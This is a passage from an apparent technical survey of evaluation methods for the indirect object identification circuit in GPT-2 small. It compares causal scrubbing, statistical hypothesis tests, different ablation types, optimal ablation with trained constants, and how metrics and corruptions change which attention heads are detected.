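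uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also noticed that the worst prompts often involve a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit that are otherwise dormant. The ten worst cases alone are thin evidence for this, since they contain only six different normal prompts, and a single prompt about a kiss accounts for four of them. If the explanation is right, however, some components belong in the circuit for certain objects and not for others, and an average over all objects would hide them.

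### Causal scrubbing

Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, tested it with causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. Causal scrubbing treats the model as a collection of separate paths from input to output. The tester replaces activations along these paths with activations from other prompts, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis about the circuit is correct. For example, if a head detects only whether a number is even, replacing its output with its output on another even number should not affect performance. A large drop in performance counts against the hypothesis.

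For IOI, Variengien ran the paths inside the circuit on the original prompt and all other paths on a prompt with the same template but a random subject and indirect object. These replacements are also IOI prompts, not ABC prompts. Variengien ran two versions of the test on 100 prompts.

| Version | Logit difference (mean ± standard deviation) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP blocks available on every path, with only the circuit's heads left unscrubbed | 1.854 ± 2.127 | 50% |
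| Only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, with specified exceptions at its inputs | 0.831 ± 2.127 | 22% |

The version that recovers 50% matches the 2022 claims more closely, because that study left the MLP blocks unexplained and intact. This version tracks each head's queries, keys and values separately, and does the same for token positions. The stricter version prevents heads in the circuit from influencing one another through intermediate MLP blocks.

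Variengien gives two reasons why even the looser version scored so far below 87%. First, replacing activations with those from another prompt hurts performance more than replacing them with a mean, because the other prompt's activations carry information about the wrong names. Second, the original test selects nodes rather than paths, so the name movers at END can still receive the correct output of the induction heads at S2 by a route that is not in the diagram. Causal scrubbing selects paths, so it replaces the output on that route with the output from the other prompt.

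The standard deviations are larger than the means, so the circuit's performance again varies widely from prompt to prompt. The means are fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.21 over 100 prompts. Variengien suspected that different names activate different internal structures in the model. After these results, Variengien was less confident in the explanation but did not seriously doubt its main claims. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for the task, but that many more paths matter and have no short description.

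Two differences between the tests may explain why removing unlisted paths lowers the score to 50% here, while removing unlisted edges raised it to about 150% in Miller and colleagues' test. Miller and colleagues obtained their highest scores with averages over ABC prompts, while Variengien used individual prompts with a competing answer. A path test is also stricter than an edge test, because permitted edges may form a path that the hypothesis does not include. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

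### Three tests with a pass mark

Percentage scores don't set a threshold for how close is close enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual requirements for a circuit into pass-or-fail statistical tests and applies them to six circuits from earlier work. The IOI circuit failed all three of the strict tests, while the two circuits in small models with a known, hand-written algorithm passed every test.

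*Equivalence* asks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the circuit passes as long as the data are compatible with

$$\left|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\right|<\epsilon$$

for a small tolerance $\epsilon$. This test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that overshot wildly on half the prompts and undershot wildly on the rest would pass. The IOI circuit's failure therefore means that its errors lean in one direction, in addition to varying from prompt to prompt.

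The *independence* test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the rest of the model should contain no information about it, so its score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score. For the IOI circuit, the two scores were related. This agrees with the poor completeness scores in the 2022 study and suggests that the circuit is missing some components or connections.

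The *minimality* test checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges. To estimate the effect of removing a useless edge, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing an added one. The IOI circuit has at least one such edge.

This result is consistent with the 2022 study's finding that every head passes that study's minimality criterion. Wang and colleagues could first remove other heads that might compensate, while Shi and colleagues remove one edge from an otherwise complete circuit. In a circuit with eight backup heads, an edge may look useless only because its substitute is still working. A head can also have one useless edge and several useful ones, so the test does not show that any head is unnecessary.

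Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, which compared the published circuits with various kinds of random circuits, and found that the published ones are far from random. The strict tests show that the IOI circuit is not an exact and complete account of the behaviour, and Wang and colleagues had not claimed that it was, but the comparison with random circuits shows that their selection captured something real.

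### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue from the varying scores that, in general, a set of prompts does not determine a correct circuit until the researcher has also chosen an ablation and a metric. They demonstrate this with a model whose algorithm is known exactly.

The model comes from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer without training. The program, X-Proportion, reads a sequence of letters and outputs at each position the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The working parts of the model are its input, one MLP block and one attention head.

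One edge runs directly from the input to the attention head. The only information on this edge that the head uses is the position of each letter. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on how the researcher removes it:

1. Under zero ablation, the position information disappears. The head can no longer do its job, so the edge belongs to the circuit.
2. Under counterfactual ablation, the replacement comes from another sequence, such as "z, w, w, y, x". The third letter is still in third place, so the position information is the same as before. The output does not change, and the edge does not belong to the circuit.

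Both answers are correct, but they address different questions. Working out the positions is part of the task under zero ablation, whereas counterfactual ablation takes them as given.

Conmy and colleagues had already used X-Proportion and another compiled model to test ACDC and two other search algorithms. Their answer key listed the edges necessary under zero ablation, but the algorithms replaced activations with ones from other prompts, and none fully recovered the key. Miller and colleagues substituted a key listing the edges necessary under counterfactual ablation and adapted all three algorithms to work on edges, after which all three recovered the circuits perfectly. An algorithm can therefore score lower for omitting a component that is unnecessary under the ablation it uses. Researchers often use the published IOI circuit as an answer key too.

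Miller and colleagues divide the IOI task into predicting that the next word is a name and predicting which name it is. They recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that covers both parts, and mean ablation for finding one that covers only the choice between names. A commenter on their forum post objected that a mean over ordinary web text should work as well as zero ablation for the first purpose. They agreed that their wording had been imprecise, because "mean ablation" is incomplete unless one states which prompts the mean is taken over.

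Another objection in the discussion was that a clearly stated question determines which ablation is correct. For example, someone who wants to know what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. The researchers replied that they had meant to make this point. Li and Janson go further and argue that the right replacement for measuring a component's importance is the one that harms the model least.

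The commenter who raised the objection also doubted that anyone should want mean ablation except as a cheap approximation. Let $x$ stand for the activations inside the circuit, $y$ for the replacement activations outside it, and $f$ for the model's output. The commenter compared three quantities:

$$f(x,\mathbb{E}[y]), \qquad f(x,y), \qquad \mathbb{E}_y[f(x,y)].$$

Mean ablation computes the output for an average replacement, while counterfactual ablation computes it for a single replacement. In the commenter's view, both approximate the average output over many replacements. All three would be equal if the model were linear, but attention and the MLP blocks are nonlinear. The researchers replied that a single replacement takes no more compute than a mean, and that the practical difference is that a single replacement pushes the model towards one particular wrong output.

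The X-Proportion example explains why zero ablation and counterfactual ablation can require different circuits, since only counterfactual ablation preserves what all prompts share. But it does not explain why the IOI circuit scores lower when ablations use individual ABC prompts than when they use the mean over those prompts, because both preserve what ABC prompts share. That gap may reflect noise and nonlinearity more than a different definition of the task.

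### A different score and a different list

Miller and colleagues say that another method might have led the 2022 researchers to a different circuit, and perhaps to a different algorithm. In their IOI experiments, they rescore the published circuit and do not search for a new one, so their results do not show this. A different score does not establish that a search would produce a different list of heads, because the score and the list are only loosely connected. In the 2022 study, the naive circuit of 13 heads matched the model's average about as well as all 26 heads did.

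The score can also change drastically while the heads stay the same. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the published circuit on two prompt variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, which break the assumptions behind the simple rule of discarding the repeated name. The circuit vastly outperformed the full model on these variants, which is a serious mismatch by the standard of faithfulness. It did so through a mechanism that does not arise on normal IOI prompts, but most of the heads kept the functions that Wang and colleagues had assigned them. When the researchers searched for new circuits on the variants, they found every component of the original again, and the only additions were edges from the extra words in the prompt.

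## How does a head's importance change with the replacement value?

Miller and colleagues kept the list of 26 heads fixed and varied the test. Li and Janson instead measured how important each component is and how much that importance depends on the value that replaces its output. They applied six kinds of ablation to every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, then searched for IOI circuits using four of them.

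They measure a component's importance by its loss, the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the ablated model's, averaged over IOI prompts. Ablating a component with a loss near zero barely changes the predictions.

### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing a head's output with another value can worsen the model's performance in two ways. *Deletion* removes information the head was carrying, and *spoofing* inserts information that is false for the current prompt. If head 9.6's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about Paul and Anna, the model loses a signal for "Mary" and gains one for "Anna". The measured drop in performance combines both effects, but only deletion reflects how much the model relies on the head.

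Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own correct label. One component carries all the information about which input the classifier has received, and the intact classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappears, a sensible response is to give each label a probability of one half. The loss is then

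$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((1,0)\,\|\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\big)=\ln 2\approx 0.69.$$

If the replacement is instead the component's output on the other input, the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong label and 0 to the correct one, so the loss is infinite. The component and the information it carries are the same in both cases, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the replacement value.

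Spoofing can also occur when the inserted value contradicts information from the intact components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Such combinations are not necessarily harmful, and changing almost any component's output creates one, because the outputs are so closely related. The harm depends on how later components respond. An unusual value does no harm if they treat it like the original, but even an ordinary value from another prompt can give them wrong information about the current one.

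### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by using the constant $a^*$ with the lowest loss. The loss from setting a component's output to $a$ is

$$L(a)=\mathbb{E}_X\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X,a)\big).$$

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower loss than $a^*$. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let $R$ be any such replacement. It may be fixed, like zero or the mean, or random, like an activation from another IOI prompt.
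2. Suppose $R$ takes the value $a$. Because $R$ is independent of $X$, knowing its value does not change the mix of prompts, so the expected loss is $L(a)$.
3. The overall loss is therefore the average $\mathbb{E}_R[L(R)]$. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, so $\mathbb{E}_R[L(R)]\ge L(a^*)$.

The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It does not cover counterfactual ablation, because that replacement comes from a variant of the current prompt. It also does not cover the averages that Wang and colleagues took within each template, because these carry information about which template the prompt uses. The guarantee applies only to the loss being minimised, so another constant might preserve the logit difference better.

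When Li and Janson ablate a single component, they train a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. For an attention head, the constant replaces the head's output before the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, so it can change the residual stream only in directions that the head can write in.

The mean would already be the best constant if the model's later computation were linear in the component's output and the loss were a squared distance. Attention and MLP blocks are not linear, so the mean can be a poor choice. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning networks, approximates the loss by a quadratic function and obtains a formula for the best constant:

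$$c^*=\frac{\sum_s h_s A_s}{\sum_s h_s}-\frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}.$$

Here $A_s$ is a unit's activation on example $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss there. The first term is a mean activation that gives more weight to examples where the loss curves more sharply. The second term corrects for any overall slope. If the curvature is the same for every example and the slopes cancel, $c^*$ is the ordinary mean. The pruning method removes the units with the smallest predicted increase in loss and replaces each with its $c^*$.

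### A different order of importance

Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. The table compares the resulting rankings with the ranking under counterfactual ablation. It also gives, for the median component, the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each of the other methods.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss |
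|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over prompts with changed names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical component, the loss from mean ablation is three times the loss from optimal ablation, and the loss from zero ablation is nine times as large. Optimal ablation's trained constant contains no more information about the prompt than zero or the mean does, so deleting information cannot explain the excess loss. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing. If they are right, about two thirds of a typical component's measured importance under mean ablation comes from using the mean as the replacement value.

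The replacement value changes the order of the components as well as the size of the losses. The rank correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation is only 0.590, where 1 would mean the same order. A researcher who took the top 26 components by zero ablation would therefore probably get a different set from one who used counterfactual ablation. But a rank correlation gives all 156 components equal weight, including the many that hardly matter, so the most important heads could keep their places while the others change order. Li and Janson don't report the scores for individual heads needed to check this.

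Li and Janson compare optimal ablation with counterfactual ablation because counterfactual ablation takes its replacement value from a sentence with nearly all the same words, which limits contradictions with the rest of the model. However, counterfactual ablation is not a true measure of importance, because it removes only part of the information and can still insert the wrong names. Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the better measure. The correlation of 0.907 between the two methods therefore shows that they largely agree, but doesn't show that either is right.

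Li and Janson also describe the counterfactual prompts inconsistently. In the main text, the prompts have three distinct names, which removes the repetition. An example in an appendix changes "Alice and Bob … Alice" to "Charlie and David … Charlie", which keeps the repetition and its position. Their conference slides also use three distinct names, so the appendix example is probably a mistake. If the experiments had used prompts like the appendix example, counterfactual ablation would have left the position signal intact, and heads that carry that signal would have seemed less important.

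### Why random prompts do so much damage

Resample ablation is unusually disruptive on IOI because the task has many templates. In Li and Janson's example prompt, two friends, Alice and Bob, find a bone in a store and Alice hands it over. The replacement activations might come from "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument, and Charlie said to", padded at the front to equal length. The two prompts have different words at almost every position. An activation usually contains information about the word at its position and the words nearby, so the replacement brings in false information about the whole sentence as well as the names.

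Resample ablation does much less damage on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The prompts differ only in the noun and the year, as in "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18". In one comparison of optimised circuits, resample ablation gave 6.7 times the loss of mean ablation on IOI (1.779 against 0.264), but only 1.7 times on Greater-Than (0.056 against 0.033).

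Misaligned words may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks differ in other ways. Variengien's causal scrubbing experiment kept the template fixed and changed only the names, but the circuit recovered only half of the logit difference, so wrong names evidently reduce recovery even when the other words line up.

### Searching for edges and constants together

The goal of a circuit search is to cut as many edges as possible while keeping the loss low. ACDC tests edges one at a time, which is impractical with optimal ablation because the best constants depend on which other edges have been cut, so every test would require retraining them. Li and Janson therefore developed Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), which can train the constants and the choice of edges together.

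UGS gives each edge $k$ a probability $\theta_k$ of belonging to the circuit. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a coefficient $\alpha_k$ for every edge. The edge then carries $\alpha_k$ times its normal value plus $1-\alpha_k$ times the replacement, so 1 keeps the edge and 0 cuts it.
2. Set most coefficients to 0 or 1, with 1 more likely when $\theta_k$ is high. With probability $\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$, draw the coefficient uniformly between 0 and 1 instead. This happens most often for edges that are still undecided.
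3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence from its normal output.
4. For each edge with an intermediate coefficient, calculate how the loss changes with $\alpha_k$, and adjust $\theta_k$ accordingly. A penalty on the number of edges pushes all the probabilities down.
5. Under optimal ablation, also update the constants, using only the edges that this step has cut completely.

The uniform draw works because of a basic fact of calculus. If $\ell(\alpha)$ is the loss when one edge has coefficient $\alpha$, then

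$$\int_0^1 \ell'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\ell(1)-\ell(0).$$

The average slope over uniformly drawn coefficients therefore equals the full difference between keeping the edge and cutting it. UGS estimates this difference for many edges in the same run, assuming that the partly cut edges do not interfere much with one another. At the end, it keeps the edges with $\theta_k$ above 0.5.

The penalty also affects which heads remain. It grows with each edge in the circuit, and grows more if the edge is attached to a component with few other edges. Li and Janson prefer circuits that pass through fewer components, so a head with a single useful connection is more likely to be removed than if the penalty only counted edges.

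Under counterfactual ablation, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges, about 1.2% of the total, with a loss of 0.220. ACDC needed about twice as many edges to reach a comparable loss, and its best circuit of similar size had nearly twice the loss. UGS also outperformed the other searches under mean, resample and optimal ablation.

Li and Janson then ran UGS separately under each ablation and compared the best circuits of the same size. At 1,000 edges, the loss was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

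The experiments show that scores and rankings depend on the replacement value, but not which heads would enter or leave the list as a result. Neither the paper nor its appendices list the heads in any of these circuits.

### How far the published circuit is from the best

The search also found circuits with lower loss than the published one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit with the same number of edges has 29% lower loss. Under each of the other three ablations, a smaller circuit has 84–85% lower loss.

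Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation. Wang and colleagues built their circuit from a detailed study of the mechanism, so it probably contains the important components. If a method scores that circuit far below the best, spoofing is probably exaggerating the loss.

This argument assumes that the published circuit is good, so it can't also be evidence for the 26 heads. Another possible explanation for the results is that trained constants compensate for whatever the published circuit lacks, which would make a mediocre circuit look nearly as good as the best one.

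### Can a trained constant do some of the work?

A constant is the same on every prompt, so it can supply what all IOI prompts have in common but cannot indicate whether the answer is "Mary" or "John". Every prompt calls for a name, and the KL divergence covers the model's whole output, so a constant that makes names more likely could lower the loss even if no remaining component did so. A head that had the same output on every IOI prompt would have zero importance under optimal ablation, however much the model depended on it, because a constant could reproduce its output exactly. The same is true of mean ablation over IOI prompts. This is an example of Miller and colleagues' point that the ablation determines the task.

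To check whether the constants alone could produce the behaviour, Li and Janson compared optimised circuits with random ones of 400 to 500 edges. For this comparison, they trained the constants for 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000.

| | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of random circuits | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| Loss of the optimised circuit | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
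| Ratio | 17 | 3.7 | 22 | 15 |

Random circuits did better with trained constants than with any other replacement, but their loss was still 15 times that of the optimised circuit. In a smaller check, longer training barely improved them. The constants evidently cannot make an arbitrary set of components perform the task.

However, random circuits are an easier comparison than a circuit that lacks one important head but retains a substitute the model does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation might activate such unused mechanisms, but they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because a model with many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity.

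That assumption fits IOI poorly. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, other heads compensated and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Any ablation can trigger such compensation, but optimal ablation selects the value that gives the best performance, which may be the one that makes the substitute heads most effective. A low loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that the model can perform well without a head, but not that it makes no use of the head when it is available.

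### One constant for every receiver

In the circuit experiments, Li and Janson restrict the constants further by using only one per component. This constant is the same at every token position and for every later component that no longer receives the first component's real output. Mean ablation keeps a separate average for each position, so the proof does not guarantee that optimal ablation will have a lower loss here. Optimal ablation still had a lower loss than mean ablation, which strengthens the result.

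Using a single constant for each head assumes that one value can be neutral everywhere the head's output is used. This is doubtful for heads 0.1 and 3.0 in the published circuit, because their effect through the values of the S-inhibition heads is opposite to their effect through the keys. The best constant for the values may be a bad choice for the keys, and the shared constant has to be a compromise. Part of the remaining loss may therefore still be spoofing.

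Using a separate constant for each edge could reduce the lowest achievable loss but never raise it. Li and Janson decided against this because it would mean training up to 32,491 constants instead of 157, which might give the model extra computing capacity. They also wanted cutting all of a component's outgoing edges to have the same effect as ablating the component. Their choice is reasonable, but "the lowest possible loss" still depends on how many constants are allowed.

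Li and Janson also propose replacing a component's output with one of several constants, using whichever works best on each prompt. If two constants were enough to reproduce the component's effect, it would essentially be sorting prompts into two classes. This method might suit heads that signal whether the subject came first or second, but Li and Janson only describe it and do not apply it to IOI.

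### Best case and worst case

Li and Janson call optimal ablation "in a certain sense, a canonical choice". It is canonical in the sense that it measures how well the model could perform without a given component. The prompts, the loss and the permitted constants together determine the lowest loss, which may change if any of them changes. The proof does not establish that this is the right way to define importance, and Li and Janson accept that there may be no rigorous way to single out one measure as correct.

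Some later work adopts nearly the opposite standard. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides a model's weights into small pieces and treats a piece as fully unimportant only if removing any amount of it leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) enforces a similar requirement partly by searching for the combination of removals that does the *most* damage. For any set of replacement values,

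$$\min_a L(a)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_a[L(a)]\;\le\;\max_a L(a).$$

Optimal ablation measures a head's minimum importance across replacement values, resample ablation measures an average, and an adversarial test measures the maximum. If all three tested heads one at a time with the same cut-off, optimal ablation would give the shortest list of heads and the adversarial test the longest. An adversarial test needs limits on the replacement value, because a large enough constant in almost any head would ruin the output. The weight-based methods have such limits, since they only scale each piece between zero and full strength.

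Optimal ablation has not become the standard way to test circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) use mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions optimal ablation as an alternative but uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

### The 26 heads with trained constants

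In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used trained constants to test the published 26 heads and three circuits from automated searches, with a separate set trained for each circuit. The table gives the share of the full model's logit difference that each circuit recovers, on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. The counterfactual prompts came from the same template but could change the place and object as well as the names.

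| Circuit | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Of the four circuits, the published one is second closest to the full model under mean ablation, third under optimal ablation and last under counterfactual ablation. Its score is lower with optimal ablation's trained constants than with the mean, so the constants do not exaggerate the margin between the names. But the four circuits' scores are much closer together under optimal ablation than under the other two methods. This could mean that the constants have removed misleading differences due to spoofing, or hidden real differences between the circuits.

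Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the circuits reproduce the full model's mistakes. On 884 of 100,000 test prompts, the model wrongly scored the repeated name above the indirect object. With trained constants, the 26 heads matched the model on almost all the prompts it got right but on only 10.0% of those it got wrong, answering the rest correctly. Mean ablation reproduced 15.2% of the mistakes and counterfactual ablation 40.6%. The counterfactual figure is higher partly because the circuit performed worse overall, matching only about 91% of the model's correct answers.

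The constants minimise the average loss, and the model makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so those mistakes have little influence on the training. A constant also can't restore whatever makes the model fail on one prompt and not on another. Restoring omitted heads was much more effective. Zhang and colleagues searched for additions to the published circuit under mean ablation and selected 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes.

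The additions include heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10 at the position of the indirect object. The published circuit contains 0.1 and 0.10 only at S2, and does not contain 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6. These five heads alter the keys that the name movers use to find the correct name. Restoring the altered keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 newly recovered mistakes. A larger group of the mistakes involved the S-inhibition heads, which are already on the list but behave differently when they receive information about the object in the sentence. Passing their altered signal to the name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 mistakes.

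The enlarged circuit also reproduced more of the mistakes under counterfactual ablation (60.9%, up from 40.9%) and matched more of the correct answers (97.7%, up from 91.4%). The benefit of the added heads therefore does not depend on the mean ablation used to find them.

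## How do the metric and the corrupted prompt decide which heads are detected?

Li and Janson showed that a head's rank depends on the replacement value, but they did not publish the heads in their circuits. Zhang and Nanda named the heads in experiments presented at ICLR 2024. They ran one repair experiment on GPT-2 small with each combination of two ways of corrupting the prompt and three metrics, and got five different lists of heads from the six versions.

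### Six versions of one experiment

The experiment used 500 IOI prompts, and both corruptions changed only S2. *Name swapping* replaces S2 with the indirect object, which makes "John" the right answer in the example. *Gaussian noise* adds random numbers to the embedding of S2, the vector the model starts from at that position. Zhang and Nanda set the noise size to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

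They then restored one head at a time, at all positions, and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations above or below the mean. A negative effect means restoring the head made the prediction worse.

| Corruption and metric | Name movers (of 3) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Induction (of 2) | Duplicate token (of 2) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
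| Swap, probability | 1: 9.9 | 3: 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 1: 5.5 | 0 | 1: 10.7 |
| Swap, logit difference | 1: 9.9 | 3: 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 1: 5.5 | 0 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap, KL divergence | 1: 9.9 | 3: 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 1: 5.5 | 0 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 2: 7.9, 8.6 | 1: 5.5 | 1: 3.0 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1: 9.9 | 3: 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 1: 5.5 | 1: 3.0 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 |
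| Noise, KL divergence | 0 | 2: 7.9, 8.6 | 1: 5.5 | 0 | 2: 10.7, 11.10 |

The counts leave out the "fuzzy" heads. One of these, duplicate token head 0.10, also passed the cut-off under noise with either probability or KL divergence as the metric, but as a head that harms performance.

All nine detected heads belong to the published circuit. This is good evidence for those nine, because the circuit contains fewer than one in five of the model's heads and a random selection would almost certainly have included heads outside it. Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 appear in all six versions. But no version found more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads, and every version missed 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three heads that write the answer. Zhang and Nanda conclude that the 2022 study's manual inspection and path patching were both necessary to find the whole circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026)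 also describes the lists for this task as incomplete under every combination of method and metric.

The cut-off partly explains the short lists. At most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations from their mean, so the rule can never detect more than 36 of the 144 heads. A few very large effects also increase the standard deviation, which pushes moderate effects below the cut-off. Whether a head passes therefore depends on the other heads' effects as well as its own.

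### A negative head under three metrics

Negative heads lower the score of the correct name, so they show most clearly how the metrics differ. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the intact model gives IO a logit of 2, S a logit of 0 and the third token a logit of 2. The table shows the effect of removing one head from this normal run. The last column is the KL divergence from the intact model's output.

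| Head removed | Logits of IO, S and other | Logit difference | Probability of IO | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0 |
| A negative head | 3, 0, 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| A head that raises IO | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| A head that raises both names | 1, −1, 2 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Removing the negative head improves the model's performance as measured by logit difference and probability, so a search that maximises performance would drop the head. But it also increases the KL divergence from the model's original output, so a search that preserves that output would keep the head.

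KL divergence is also 0.12 in the next two rows, although one of these heads helps with the choice of name and the other does not affect it. A researcher who looks only at KL divergence after removing heads can tell that each of them matters, but not what it does. The last row illustrates Zhang and Nanda's main argument for logit difference. A head that raises all names equally is important to the model, but they do not think it belongs in a circuit for choosing between names, and only logit difference excludes it.

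Heimersheim and Nanda regard as unsolved the related problem that a circuit without the negative heads can look complete while missing much of the mechanism, as the naive circuit did. KL divergence penalises a circuit for performing better than the full model, but it also responds to changes in the output unrelated to the task.

Zhang and Nanda instead restored heads in a corrupted run, which changes how the scores behave. Suppose that corruption reverses the two names' logits, giving 0, 2 and 2, and that restoring a negative head lowers IO to −1. The logit difference falls from −2 to −3, the probability of IO falls from 0.06 to 0.02, and the KL divergence from the normal output rises from 0.81 to 1.24. By all three metrics, the head now appears harmful. But the probability can't fall much, because it is already close to zero before the head is restored.

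Head 11.10 was not detected using probability after name swapping because the corrupted model gave the original IO name an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the cut-off, two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. To pass, a negative head had to remove almost all of the remaining probability. Head 10.7 did, but head 11.10 scored only −0.022. With noise, the probability of the IO name was still 0.13, which was high enough for both heads to pass.

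Zhang and Nanda confirmed the explanation with ABC prompts. With these prompts, the probability of the original IO name was about 0.0005. The probability metric detected neither negative head, while logit difference could still detect them.

### Why noise makes head 0.10 look harmful

In a normal run, head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 and helps the model by signalling the repeated name. But when the prompt was corrupted with noise, restoring the head lowered the probability of IO and moved the output further from normal. It also lowered the logit difference, though not enough for the head to count as detected. Restoring the head had no similar effect when the prompt was corrupted by swapping names.

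Zhang and Nanda found that head 0.10's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. The head is in the first layer, so its input is the noisy embedding itself. The vector at S2 no longer resembles the one for "John" at S1, so the head can't detect the repetition. Swapping names doesn't have this effect, because "Mary" at S2 still matches the earlier "Mary".

The attention pattern shows that noise breaks the head, but it does not fully explain the negative score. The repair experiment restores the head's normal output, so the model receives the correct signal about repetition. The harm must therefore arise when later components combine that signal with the noisy information still at S2.

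More recent measurements suggest that noise exaggerated an effect that also occurs without it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) restored and removed each head using 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts, which both consist of ordinary words. Restoring head 0.10 in the ABC run lowered the logit difference by 0.012 (95% confidence interval ±0.007), and removing it from the normal run lowered the logit difference by 0.172. Head 0.1, another duplicate token head, had larger effects in the same directions, lowering the logit difference by 0.142 when restored and by 0.181 when removed. A duplicate token head can therefore help an intact model but slightly harm one that lacks the signals that normally accompany it.

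Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the rest of the model too, because it produces embeddings that the model never met in training. They give two further pieces of evidence:

1. On normal prompts, the name movers give IO an average of 0.58 of their attention. After name swapping, the pattern is the same with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the name movers divide their attention, with 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1.
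2. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads after name swapping brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, which is a full recovery. The same repair under noise reached only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal.

The first result is weak evidence of disruption, because divided attention may be normal when the model lacks information about which name is repeated. The second result is stronger evidence, because the repair supplies that information and the name movers still don't use it properly. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative.

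Researchers who use noise must also choose its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than usual, the model may still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to repair. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the amplitude between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small and searched for a circuit at each level. The selected components changed with the amplitude, and the agreement between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes to see which parts of a circuit survive. Some researchers still use a single level. For example, *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context misleads language models, adds noise at the same three standard deviations.

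### Which names change

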